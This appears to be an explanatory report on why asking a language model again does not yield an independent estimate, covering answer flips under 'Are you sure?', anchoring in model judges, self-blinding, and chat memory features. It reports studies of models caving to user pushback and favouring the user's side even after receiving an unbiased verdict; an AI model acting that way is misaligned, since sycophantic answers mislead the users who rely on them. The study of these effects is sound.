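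The order of the answers could help distinguish these explanations. Over 30 independent, uniform draws, the digit 7 appears three times on average, but the count lies between one and five in nearly nine chats out of ten. If almost every chat contained exactly three 7s, the model would be balancing its list, and each digit would depend on the ones before it.

Older models balance lists this way within a single reply. *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance* (2024) found that ChatGPT gave the same digit twice in a row less often than people or a random number generator did. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), each of GPT-4's simulated coin flips was strongly negatively correlated with the previous one.

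The results on hard questions also fit the variety explanation better. On questions such as the 50th decimal digit of pi, Vo and colleagues report that models tended to shift between several options. That digit is fixed, so varying the answer doesn't correct an error. If the chat prompted useful reflection, the answers should settle on the correct digit.

Repeating a question does not always produce varied answers. When asked to vote for Trump or Biden in an imagined election, GPT-4o kept choosing Biden throughout the chat. When told to choose randomly between them, it split its answers about evenly. Vo and colleagues take the steady vote as a sign of a genuine preference. The steady vote could equally reflect the question's wording, since a voter has no reason to alternate between candidates.

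A more direct test would fill the earlier turns with invented answers, mostly 3s. If the model is balancing its list, it should then avoid 3 and choose 7 more often. Until someone runs this test, a high B-score is better evidence that the chat history changed the answers than that the answers from separate calls were biased.

### What asking again signals

A repeated question can also be evidence that the earlier answer was wrong, because people often ask again when they doubt an answer. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and users ask again after 10% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Repeats then follow right and wrong answers equally often, each making up 8% of all answers. Once a user asks again, the chance that the earlier answer was right falls from 80% to 50%, a drop of 1.39 in log-odds.

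That reasoning fails if the user asks every question twice, as in a consistency check. A repeat is then equally likely after a right answer and a wrong one, so it should not change the model's confidence. The chat usually doesn't show whether the user is repeating every question or only the ones whose answers they doubt.

The wording of the second request seems to matter more than the repetition itself. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) followed mathematics questions with the same short challenge over nine turns. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 41.4% to a low of 36.4% with "Are you sure?", from 40.7% to 30.1% with "Think again" and from 41.0% to 29.1% with "You are wrong". Just repeating the question nine times changed its accuracy by only 0.2% to 2.8%.

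This control is limited because changes in opposite directions can cancel out and leave accuracy steady. The result may also depend on the model. In the experiment by Vo and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash's B-score on hard questions was only 0.03, while the two GPT-4o models scored 0.26 and 0.35.

He and colleagues also calculate where accuracy would end up if the challenges continued forever. Let $p_{\text{loss}}$ be the chance that a model abandons a correct answer on a given turn, and $p_{\text{gain}}$ the chance that it replaces a wrong answer with the correct one. If these chances stay constant, accuracy approaches

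$$A_\infty = \frac{p_{\text{gain}}}{p_{\text{gain}} + p_{\text{loss}}}$$

If each challenge has a 10% chance of making a correct answer wrong and a 5% chance of making a wrong answer correct, accuracy approaches one third, whether it started at 90% or 10%. Repeated challenges can therefore raise accuracy on very hard questions without better reasoning. GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% on the multiple-choice questions of the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam and gained roughly 2 percentage points over the turns. He et al. suggest that random switching may explain the gain.

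### How often "Are you sure?" changes an answer

Early models changed their answers very readily. In a 2023 experiment that Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, ten models changed 46% of their answers after a bare "are you sure?" More recent models differ widely. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and tried two challenges separately on each answer. The table counts the correct answers that each model lost and gained:

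| Model | Correct at first | Lost / gained after "Are you sure?" | Lost / gained after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 / 7 | 14 / 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 / 6 | 30 / 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 / 10 | 93 / 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 / 12 | 14 / 18 |

Saadat and Nemzer did not ask the models a second time without challenging them, so some of these changes may be ordinary variability. If the second answer were another independent draw, it would have the same chance of being right as the first, and losses and gains would roughly balance. They do for Claude Sonnet 4.5 after "Are you sure?", but GPT-5.2 had 72 losses and 6 gains. It seems that GPT-5.2 responded to mild doubt as if it signaled an error, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded that way only when the user said outright that its answer was wrong.

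Small models can be equally unreliable when challenged. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model abandoned 42% and 43% of their correct answers under various kinds of pushback. When their answers were wrong, they reached the correct one under the same pushback only 12.5% and 14% of the time.

The best-controlled figures come from Huang and Zhang (2026), who tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, using about 760,000 replays of short conversations. Each conversation contained a question, the model's answer, a line of pushback and a request for a final answer. A matching conversation left out only the pushback. Huang and Zhang measured the effect of each line of pushback as the difference in how often models changed their answer with and without it.

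On 240 short moral stories, "Are you sure?" was one of the least effective user replies at getting a model to switch its answer. That question and two insults raised switching by averages of 1.8 to 2.9 percentage points, compared with 12 to 13 points when the user stated the opposite opinion. GPT-6 Astra changed its usual answer in only 2 of 24,000 replays, both times after "Are you sure?"

Moral judgements differ from mathematics problems, and Huang and Zhang subtracted the switching that happens without pushback, which Saadat and Nemzer could not do. We therefore can't conclude from these results that newer models have mostly solved the problem.

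In their control conversations, the second request expressed no doubt. On a task that required tracking two counters through many steps, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed at most 1.1% of their answers at the hardest levels tested, where independent answers would have differed 27% to 41% of the time. So in the same kind of chat, an earlier answer can pull the next one strongly toward it after a neutral request and push it away after a sceptical one.

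### When the user withdraws a supporting fact

A user may also ask again because some of the evidence has changed. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) studies what happens when a fact that supported the first answer no longer holds. In its simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B, the user withdraws the statement about priority, and the model answers again. B is still correct because B also has the highest score. In other cases, a different candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

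Ten open-weight models all answered the first question correctly. After the withdrawal, they kept a still-correct answer 46.7% of the time on average and made a needed change 93.1% of the time. The 93.1% figure is poor evidence that the models reconsidered the scores, because a model that always dropped the first candidate would also do well when a change was needed.

Results were less uniform on harder tasks. On FOLIO, a test of logical reasoning, accuracy was 30.9% when the answer should have stayed the same and 81.3% when it should have changed. On bAbI, which requires keeping track of changing situations, accuracy was higher when the answer should have stayed the same (64.5%) than when it should have changed (56.4%). On the simplest task, letting the models write a brief explanation before answering raised accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% when the answer should have stayed the same, so they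 still got about a quarter of those cases wrong.

The earlier answer may play only a small part in this. When Park and colleagues blocked the last token of the prompt from attending to that answer, accuracy on the still-correct cases in the simplest task rose by 0.9 points. They note that the information could have reached the model's output by other routes, but the result suggests that the models err mainly by treating the withdrawal of one reason as a withdrawal of the conclusion. In ordinary conversation, too, someone who takes back the reason for choosing B is often suggesting that B is wrong.

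#### Asking for an independent judgement

Park and colleagues also added instructions to the second request and tested them on five of the models. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the four tasks, when the models answered without an explanation:

| Instruction | Answer should stay | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|
| Review the remaining evidence | +3.2 | +1.9 |
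| Judge independently | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| Be accurate | +1.4 | −1.7 |
| Verify the previous answer | +0.8 | −1.7 |

Asking for an independent judgement helped most on the simplest task, where the models kept 9.4 points more of the answers that were still correct. On FOLIO, they kept 2.0 points fewer. When the answer should have stayed the same, asking for independence helped on average only 0.4 points more than a general instruction to be accurate, which suggests that the request for independence itself added little.

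Further training worked much better. Training on a task raised the models' accuracy on cases where the earlier answer was still correct by an average of 32 to 53 points, depending on the task. But training on the simplest task alone raised accuracy on the other three by only 2 to 6 points, so the models may have learned the pattern of each task more than how to reassess evidence in general.

### What predicts the direction

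How strongly an earlier answer pushes the next one away depends partly on the kind of question. Requests for a random choice produce the clearest push, and easy factual questions produce almost none unless the user objects. When the user does object, the subject also matters. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave models plausible arguments for wrong answers, and they changed their answers more often on moral disputes, security studies and law than on mathematics. This order does not hold for every model. When Huang and Zhang had a fairly confident user disagree, Claude Haiku 4.5 switched far more often on the counter-tracking task (an effect of 68 to 75 points) than on the moral stories (13 points).

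The wording of the second request also matters, though its effect differs between models. Across ten of the models Huang and Zhang tested, a model's tendency to give way to an opposite opinion had almost no correlation (−0.01) with its tendency to give way when the user just disputed the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that naming a particular alternative made models 14 to 50 points more likely to adopt it.

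Even the placement of an instruction about answer format can affect how often a model gives way to an objection. When Gupta and colleagues moved such an instruction from the objection to the original question, one small Qwen model gave way 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. Testing a single wording on a single model therefore reveals little about other combinations.

The model's initial confidence is a more consistent predictor. Huang and Zhang estimated it by drawing 21 separate answers to each moral question. An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where those answers were divided than on questions where all 21 agreed. But there were so many questions with full agreement that they still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models most affected by an opposing opinion.

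The next answer also depends on whether the first was typical of the model. When Huang and Zhang put one of a model's less common answers into the conversation, most models tended to return to their usual answer, largely regardless of the user's comment. A test that counts every such return as deference to the user overstates the user's influence.

Ideally, new evidence would decide which way a model revises its answer, but a user's disagreement is often only an assertion, and Kumaran and colleagues found that models give opposing advice too much weight. On the counter-tracking task, Huang and Zhang could check whether a challenge made the model recalculate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% under four of the six civil challenges. Of those worked replies, 85% to 94% were correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without showing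 its working, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones.

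## Why telling the model to ignore its earlier answer falls short

The easiest way to ask for an independent re-estimate is to add a sentence to the second request, such as "Disregard your previous answer and start afresh." This keeps the useful parts of the chat, but in the bridge example it also keeps the earlier answer of 70% and any visible reasoning behind it.

The old figure can affect the new estimate even if the model never mentions it. If the figure pulls the new estimate upward, the model has to lower that estimate by exactly the right amount to follow the instruction perfectly.

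In an early study, Lou and Sun told GPT-4 and GPT-4o to ignore another forecaster's prediction, but both models' answers still followed the predictions on all 12 questions of this kind. When the predictions for Ottawa's temperature were 60°F and 76°F, GPT-4o's average answers were 15.3 degrees apart without the instruction and 15.6 degrees apart with it. The instruction did narrow the gap on some questions. Reasoning step by step and reflecting on the answer did not reliably fix the problem either.

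Showing GPT-4 both predictions worked better when one was higher than its usual answer and the other was lower. In that case, it estimated 68.5°F for Ottawa, compared with 68°F when it saw neither. But the estimate still wasn't independent, because the predictions influenced it in opposite directions and the effects happened to cancel. When both predictions were higher or both were lower than its usual answer, the method failed.

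### Judges that can see an earlier score

Many of Lou and Sun's hints were informative, whereas Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed models random numbers in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They studied language models that companies use as judges to score texts and decide whether to accept them. When a judge scores a revised text, the previous score is often still in its context.

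The researchers used 20 fixed texts, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight models scored them from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as acceptance. In one condition, the model saw only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. In another, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a random prior score between 0 and 3.99. In a third, the prompt described the text as a revision but gave no attempt number or prior score. The researchers attempted 192,000 calls and got 185,271 usable scores.

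The table compares the judgements made with the prior score and attempt number with those made without any such information:

| Model | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
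| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

For every model except Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% interval for the change in score was entirely below zero. The interval for Claude 4.5 Sonnet was wide, from −1.139 to −0.245, because the effect varied a lot across the 20 texts. The increases in acceptance for the last two models could easily be due to chance.

Every prior score was below the pass mark, so the judges may have shifted their scores because they anchored on the number or because it implied that an earlier version had failed. GPT-4.1's token probabilities for one creative-writing text suggest the second explanation. The model had a 93% chance of giving a 5 without a prior score but almost always gave a 4 when shown one, and a prior score of 1.0 had nearly the same effect as one of 3.9.

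#### What a warning changed

Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried two remedies on GPT-4.1 with a single summarisation task. In one, they asked the judge to analyse each criterion separately before scoring. In the other, they warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision details, which "MUST NOT influence your judgment".

| Prompt | Average without a prior score | Average with a prior score | Difference |
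|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

Neither remedy reduced the total effect, and step-by-step analysis increased it by nearly half. The warning raised the judge's scores in both the shown and the hidden condition. When there was nothing to disregard, the average rose from 4.245 to 4.500. Comparing only the warned score of 4.043 with the ordinary unexposed score of 4.245 would therefore wrongly suggest that the warning had halved the effect. To test such an instruction properly, an experimenter has to include it in both conditions.

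Under the ordinary prompt, each additional point in the prior score raised the new score by about 0.27 points. The warning reduced this effect to almost zero, but the presence of any prior score still lowered the new score by 0.46 points. A developer who tested the warning only by replacing one prior score with another would therefore have missed this drop.

#### Wrong labels in industry data

The warning worked better on a classification task. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 441 human-labeled items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it couldn't see the old label and 11.3% when it could, so showing the wrong label and the information around it reduced corrections by 48%.

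The older model had classified the other 219 items correctly, and the researchers supplied a wrong label for these. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 items it had classified correctly without the label, it changed 17 to the wrong label it saw.

With the warning, accuracy on these 219 items was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was present, although the label could still have changed accuracy by about five points in either direction, given the uncertainty. The warning helped less on the older model's errors. GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% of them without the old label and 22.5% with it, so the label still prevented about a quarter of the corrections.

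### Asking what the model would have said

Another approach is to ask the model what it would have answered if it had not known a particular fact. People find this difficult. Once they know how an event turned out, they misjudge what they would have predicted, which is called hindsight bias. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do any better. Unlike researchers studying people, they could obtain the true answer by removing the fact and asking again.

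They used 65 yes/no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. Combining two genders with four racial groups gave 520 prompts. The blinded versions mentioned neither attribute and used "they". For each prompt, the researchers measured how far the log-odds of a "yes" were from the blinded answer:

| Request | Average gap, Qwen2.5-7B | Average gap, GPT-4.1 |
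|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

All three instructions moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and asking the models to imagine not knowing moved them by far the most. A change of 1.34 in log-odds raises the probability of a "yes" from 50% to 79%, and a change of 5.46 raises it from 50% to 99.6%. The effect on decisions is smaller where a model was already almost certain.

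The instructions seemed to help on another measure, partly reducing the average differences between demographic groups. This is compatible with the larger gaps, because an instruction can make a model treat groups more equally while also making it say "yes" more often to everyone. Equal averages aren't enough, because an independent re-estimate has to match the blinded answer in each case.

The corrections could also go too far. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants in all four racial groups. When it had to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender, it favoured female applicants instead.

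Some of the gap may come from the wording of the instructions, which could shift the answers even with nothing to ignore, as the warning to GPT-4.1 did. That would still be a problem for a user who wants the answer the original question would get in a fresh context.

#### A redacted copy in the same chat

Christian and Mazor also asked the model to rewrite each scenario without race and gender, and inserted a correct rewrite into the chat as the model's reply. They then told it to imagine it had never seen the original and to consider only the rewrite.

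This removed the statistically significant differences between groups. But the average gap from the blinded answers was 3.81 for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1, much larger than with no instruction. This suggests that, for the bridge question, pasting a clean copy of the question below the old estimate would not be a safe substitute for a fresh context.

### Letting the model ask a blinded copy

With a self-call, the model doesn't have to imagine not knowing the fact, because the copy that answers never sees it. The model still has to decide to make the call, leave the right details out of the request, and use the answer.

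Christian and Mazor gave Qwen and GPT-4.1 a tool for querying a copy of themselves that couldn't see the chat. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. When told to ignore the person's race and gender or to answer as if it didn't know them, GPT-4.1 never named either in its requests to the copy, but 18% to 33% of those requests contained gendered pronouns. For Qwen, the figure was 65% to 78%. Sometimes a model sent the scenario without the question, as if the copy could see the rest of the chat.

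The researchers therefore supplied the answer of a correctly blinded copy themselves, and both models mostly adopted it. Their answers came closer to the blinded ones than under any other method tested, and no significant differences between demographic groups remained.

#### Disputes involving the user

The models followed the copy less closely when the user had something to gain. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about when to wash up. Each prompt contained both sides' accounts in full, and only the labels showed which side was the user's. Labelling a side as the user's raised support for that side by an average of 9.34 in log-odds for GPT-4.1 and 16.10 for Qwen.

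Instructions were again unreliable. Qwen's preference for the user stayed above 11 under every instruction. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as if it didn't know, reduced its preference for the user but didn't eliminate it. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side by 5.94.

When the models received a blinded copy's verdict, their preference for the user became much smaller but remained significant. Qwen adopted the verdict 94% of the time when it favoured the user and 89% of the time when it didn't. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 83% and 76%. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they had received an unbiased answer and overrode it.

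The data don't require that conclusion, because a model that combined the copy's verdict with its own leaning toward the user would also reject unfavourable verdicts more often. Whatever the cause, a model that can still see its old estimate may adjust the copy's answer before passing it on. A program can prevent this by recording the copy's answer directly.

### Reasoning that looks independent

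A model that reasons before answering may write that it is setting its earlier estimate aside, but *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this shows the instruction worked. The researchers asked nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. Some questions were about events that happened before the models' training data ended, whose outcomes the models had probably learned, and the rest were about later events, whose outcomes they could not have known.

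If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast both groups of events equally well. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data covered major political events heavily.

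The later events could simply have been harder to predict. To check this, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from late 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's training data ended but after GPT-5.1's did. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204 (lower is better). GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions from after both models' training data ended, so DeepSeek-V3.2's advantage on the late-2024 questions probably came from having the outcomes in its training data.

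Reasoning models had larger gaps than the others, at 0.097 compared with 0.067 when all the models reasoned step by step. Yet 98.8% of their written reasoning didn't mention later events. So when a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a piece of information, that is poor evidence that the model didn't use it.

Forgetting an outcome learned in training is harder than disregarding an earlier reply, and a fresh context wouldn't help, because the knowledge is in the model's weights. The 52% figure therefore can't be used to predict how much an earlier estimate would still influence a new one.

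### When warnings help

Warnings do work in some settings. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite Sumita and colleagues' survey of six cognitive biases, which found that making a model aware of a bias can be an effective remedy. A recent experiment with stronger models also shows a large benefit.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges whether an answer cited a technical standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. In some conditions, they also saw a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the entries from this record, so for 24 replaced documents the line wrongly listed the old standard as in force. The table shows how many of these 24 errors each judge caught:

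| Judge | Documents only | With the faulty record | With the record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The warning stated that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements. It restored most of the lost catches for three of the four judges, though Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

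The false alarms also returned with the warning. The researchers included 48 older standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of them when it saw only the documents, none when it also saw the record, and 8 when it saw the record with the warning. Shah and colleagues infer that the judges went back to relying on the documents instead of weighing the two sources. That is a drawback when the record is usually right, but someone who wants an independent re-estimate wants the model to return to the original evidence.

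Shah and colleagues note that their warning, unlike the one that failed for Kapetanovic and colleagues, named a specific and true defect, and that the judge could see evidence that contradicted the record. "Disregard your previous answer" gives no reason to distrust that answer. A user who knows that the 70% came from an outdated construction schedule could say so, and that might work better. But users often ask again because they don't know whether the first answer was sound.

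### How far the results apply to the model's own estimate

None of the experiments above used an estimate that the model had produced itself. The judges saw random scores from an unnamed source, and the models that Christian and Mazor tested had to ignore personal attributes or the user's side in a dispute. The random scores are the closest match to a model's own earlier estimate, because they were answers to the same question. A person's race is not a possible answer, and a model's response to the user's side in a dispute also reflects its tendency to please the user.

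A model's own estimate could be harder to ignore than a score from elsewhere. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma stuck to a visible answer when it appeared to be its own but not when they attributed it to another model. But part of the low scores' effect may not carry over, because they implied that something had failed and an ordinary earlier estimate doesn't.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, study a situation closer to the one in this report. They chose factual questions that a model answered correctly when asked in two different wordings. A simulated user then pressed the model to accept a false answer for up to four turns. Once the model had accepted it, the researchers asked the question again and told the model to answer from its own knowledge, "disregarding any prior claims".

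Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases when it could see the whole chat, and in 42 when the researchers replaced the chat with just the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The final request was identical in both conditions, so the instruction did not cancel the effect of the chat. That effect may not come only from the model's own false answer, because the chat also contained the user's pressure. The same comparison showed no statistically significant difference for the Qwen and DeepSeek models tested, so the instruction may be adequate for some models.

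A model may reply wrongly after such an instruction without having kept its earlier answer. In an earlier run by Dutta and colleagues with five models, 68 of the 126 replies given with the full chat visible were correct, 20 repeated the false answer, and in 36 the model declined to answer or hedged.

*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) isolates the effect of the model's own replies more cleanly, though it concerns questions about videos. Deleting a model's earlier replies while keeping the user's messages raised accuracy in all six models tested, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. The result doesn't show how much of that gain an instruction to disregard the replies could have achieved.

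The evidence is therefore strong enough to conclude that the instruction doesn't guarantee independence, but too indirect to predict how much a model's second estimate would differ from a fresh one. To test this directly, researchers could ask a model for a numerical estimate, then repeat the question without any pressure, and compare the answers it gives when told to disregard the first figure with those it gives in a fresh context.

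Removing the whole chat can also do harm. Dutta and colleagues tested a procedure that, whenever the model changed its answer, asked the question in two fresh contexts and accepted the result only if both replies agreed. This cut the number of false answers that persisted from 2 in 200 to none. But on a separate set of 200 questions where the user's correction was right, the number of correct final answers fell from 163 to zero, because the fresh contexts left out the evidence for the correction along with the earlier answer.

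## Memory features and other routes by which old answers return

A new chat doesn't always give the model a fresh context, because chat products now carry information from one conversation to the next, often without the user asking. Developers' programs and agents can do the same through stored conversations, summaries and files.

A stored answer can't influence a later one unless some software puts it into the model's context. OpenAI, for example, keeps logs of developers' requests for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse, but keeping these logs doesn't put them into the model's context. Someone who wants an independent re-estimate therefore needs to know what text the model receives.

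The simplest route is the earlier turns of the same chat, which the user can see by scrolling up and exclude by opening a new chat. A temporary chat doesn't help if the user asks both times inside it. Gemini, for example, uses the last 24 hours of a temporary chat as context for its answers, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini carry over

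The simplest kind of memory feature, described in *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), writes short statements about the user and inserts all of them into the system prompt of every new conversation. Other designs search the stored material and insert only what looks relevant to the question.

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that a "Sources" list may appear below a reply that used such material. The list may not show everything that shaped the reply, and the memory summary in the settings can also leave things out. If the old estimate appears in neither, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't see it.

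Claude saves memories as separate topics while a chat is in progress, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An estimate from one chat could therefore be available in another opened a few minutes later. Memory is on by default for individual plans and off by default for Team and Enterprise plans. It covers details of the user's projects, which could well include a forecast. The user can read and delete each topic in the settings. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats, a feature with its own switch. Each search appears in the conversation as a tool call.

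Gemini uses past chats to generate what Google calls "personalised insights", and it separately follows instructions that the user has saved. Google began extending the past-chats feature to free users worldwide in February 2026. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) notes that users can ask Gemini whether it used information from past chats, but the answer is also generated by the model and can be wrong. The label "Your saved info" also sometimes appears by mistake, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

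Deleting the chat that contains the old answer may not keep that answer out of later chats. In Gemini, a deleted chat no longer personalises later replies. In Claude, memories made from the chat remain until the user deletes them too. A saved memory in ChatGPT can also outlast its chat, and OpenAI warns that deletions may not take effect immediately. ChatGPT also offers a "Don't mention this again" option, but it only reduces references to the information and leaves the source in place, so for a re-estimate it is little better than telling the model to disregard its earlier answer.

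Another company's model may also have access to the earlier answer. Google's *Make the switch* explains that Gemini can import a user's memories and full chat history from other assistants. Claude can import memories. A user who wants Gemini's opinion on an estimate from ChatGPT should first check that the import didn't include the estimate.

### Temporary and incognito chats

All three products offer a chat mode that stays out of the user's history, but these modes don't all leave out the same things. The table draws on OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* and Google's *Use Gemini Apps*.

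| | ChatGPT temporary chat | Claude incognito chat | Gemini temporary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses existing memories | Only if the user chooses "Personalized" | No | No |
| Follows custom instructions | Only if the user chooses "Personalized" | Yes, including styles and personal preferences | Not specified |
| Adds to memory | Not unless the user saves the chat | No | No |

ChatGPT only recently began offering a choice between "Personalized" and "Unpersonalized" temporary chats. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, found the menu on a free account on August 29, 2026. An older OpenAI help page described temporary chats as a "blank slate" without memories, although custom instructions still applied. Advice based on that page is now incomplete, because temporary chats can include memories. To exclude them, the user has to choose "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message and can't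 change the setting afterwards. Saving the chat later turns it into a regular one, so the second estimate could then influence a third.

In a Claude incognito chat, the remaining risk is the user's own profile. A preference for short answers is unlikely to matter much, but a profile that says a bridge project has a 70% chance of opening on time would bring that old figure into the chat. Incognito mode is unavailable inside projects, where the user can instead switch memory off for a single chat before the first message. Anthropic notes that Claude can still find that chat later when it searches past conversations.

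Gemini users can also sign out, which Google says makes past chats and personalised responses unavailable. This is useful for anyone unsure whether saved instructions apply in a temporary chat.

### Projects, instructions and connected files

A project groups chats that share files and background information. In Claude, each project has its own memory and summary. ChatGPT has a project-only memory setting, which lets chats refer to others in the same project but not to anything outside it. Asking again inside the original project can therefore easily bring the old answer back. A new project with project-only memory would keep it out, unless the user adds a file containing it.

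An earlier answer saved in a file or email is easy to overlook because it may no longer look like something a model wrote. If the user pasted the 70% estimate into a planning document or emailed it to a colleague, ChatGPT might find it in the user's library or Gmail. The user can search the files for the figure, disconnect the app, or ask outside the project and attach only the original evidence.

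Custom instructions also need checking for old estimates. According to OpenAI, changes to them apply only to future conversations, so a user who removes an estimate also has to open a new chat.

### A saved note about the bridge

Suppose the user opens a new chat and asks again how likely the bridge is to open on schedule. The memory feature inserts a note from the earlier chat, "user was told the project has a 70% chance of success", and the model replies 75%. This looks like a second opinion that roughly confirms the first, even though the model had the earlier answer in front of it.

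The note leaves out who gave the first answer, when, and on what evidence. It also replaces "open on schedule" with "success", which could mean something else. The model can't tell that the estimate was its own. This might weaken its tendency to keep the answer, since Gemma showed no such tendency when Kumaran and colleagues attributed its answer to another model. But the number could still act as an anchor, and the model could reasonably treat it as evidence the user got from an engineer or a project manager.

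If the model treats the note as evidence, it counts its own judgement twice. Suppose it starts from even odds, and the facts about the bridge take it to 70%, or 0.85 in log-odds. If it then treats the note as a separate judgement of equal weight, it adds another 0.85 and arrives at about 84%, although it has no new information. A real model might move less, or not at all. But if the software saved the 84% as well, the next estimate could drift further.

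A ChatGPT user can look for the note under "Sources" and among the saved memories, and then delete both the note and the original chat. It's quicker to leave them in place and ask in an unpersonalized temporary chat. A Claude user can check the profile for the figure and then ask in an incognito chat, and a Gemini user can ask in a temporary chat. In each case, the user has to supply the evidence about the bridge again, because the new chat won't contain it.

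If the model now says 60%, the note may have raised its earlier estimate, but the 15-point gap could also be ordinary variation.

### How much stored memories change answers

*PersistBench* (February 2026) tests whether models use memories when they shouldn't. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models 500 test cases, each with a question and 4 to 16 invented memories about a user. In 200 cases, the memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life. In another 200, they included the user's beliefs or attributes, while the question called for an objective answer. The other 100 checked whether a model used a memory that would help. Another language model judged the replies.

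The median failure rate was 53% for unrelated memories, 97.8% for deference to the user's beliefs and 16.5% for helpful memories. The rates for four of the models show how much they differed:

| Model | Affected by unrelated memories | Deferred to the user's beliefs | Failed to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
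| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 91.0% | 100% | 12.0% |

The first two columns overstate how often a single reply goes wrong. The researchers drew three replies per case and counted the case as a failure if any reply was bad. A failure rate of 53% on this measure means that between 22% and 53% of individual replies were bad. The lower figure applies if all cases are equally difficult, and the higher one if each case produces either three bad replies or none. For a failure rate of 97.8%, the range is 72% to 98%.

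The researchers also used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the failure rates don't measure how often memories distort answers in everyday use. The memories did have an effect, though. Swapping memories between cases cut failures by a factor of 2 to 12, and switching memory off substantially reduced deference to the user's beliefs.

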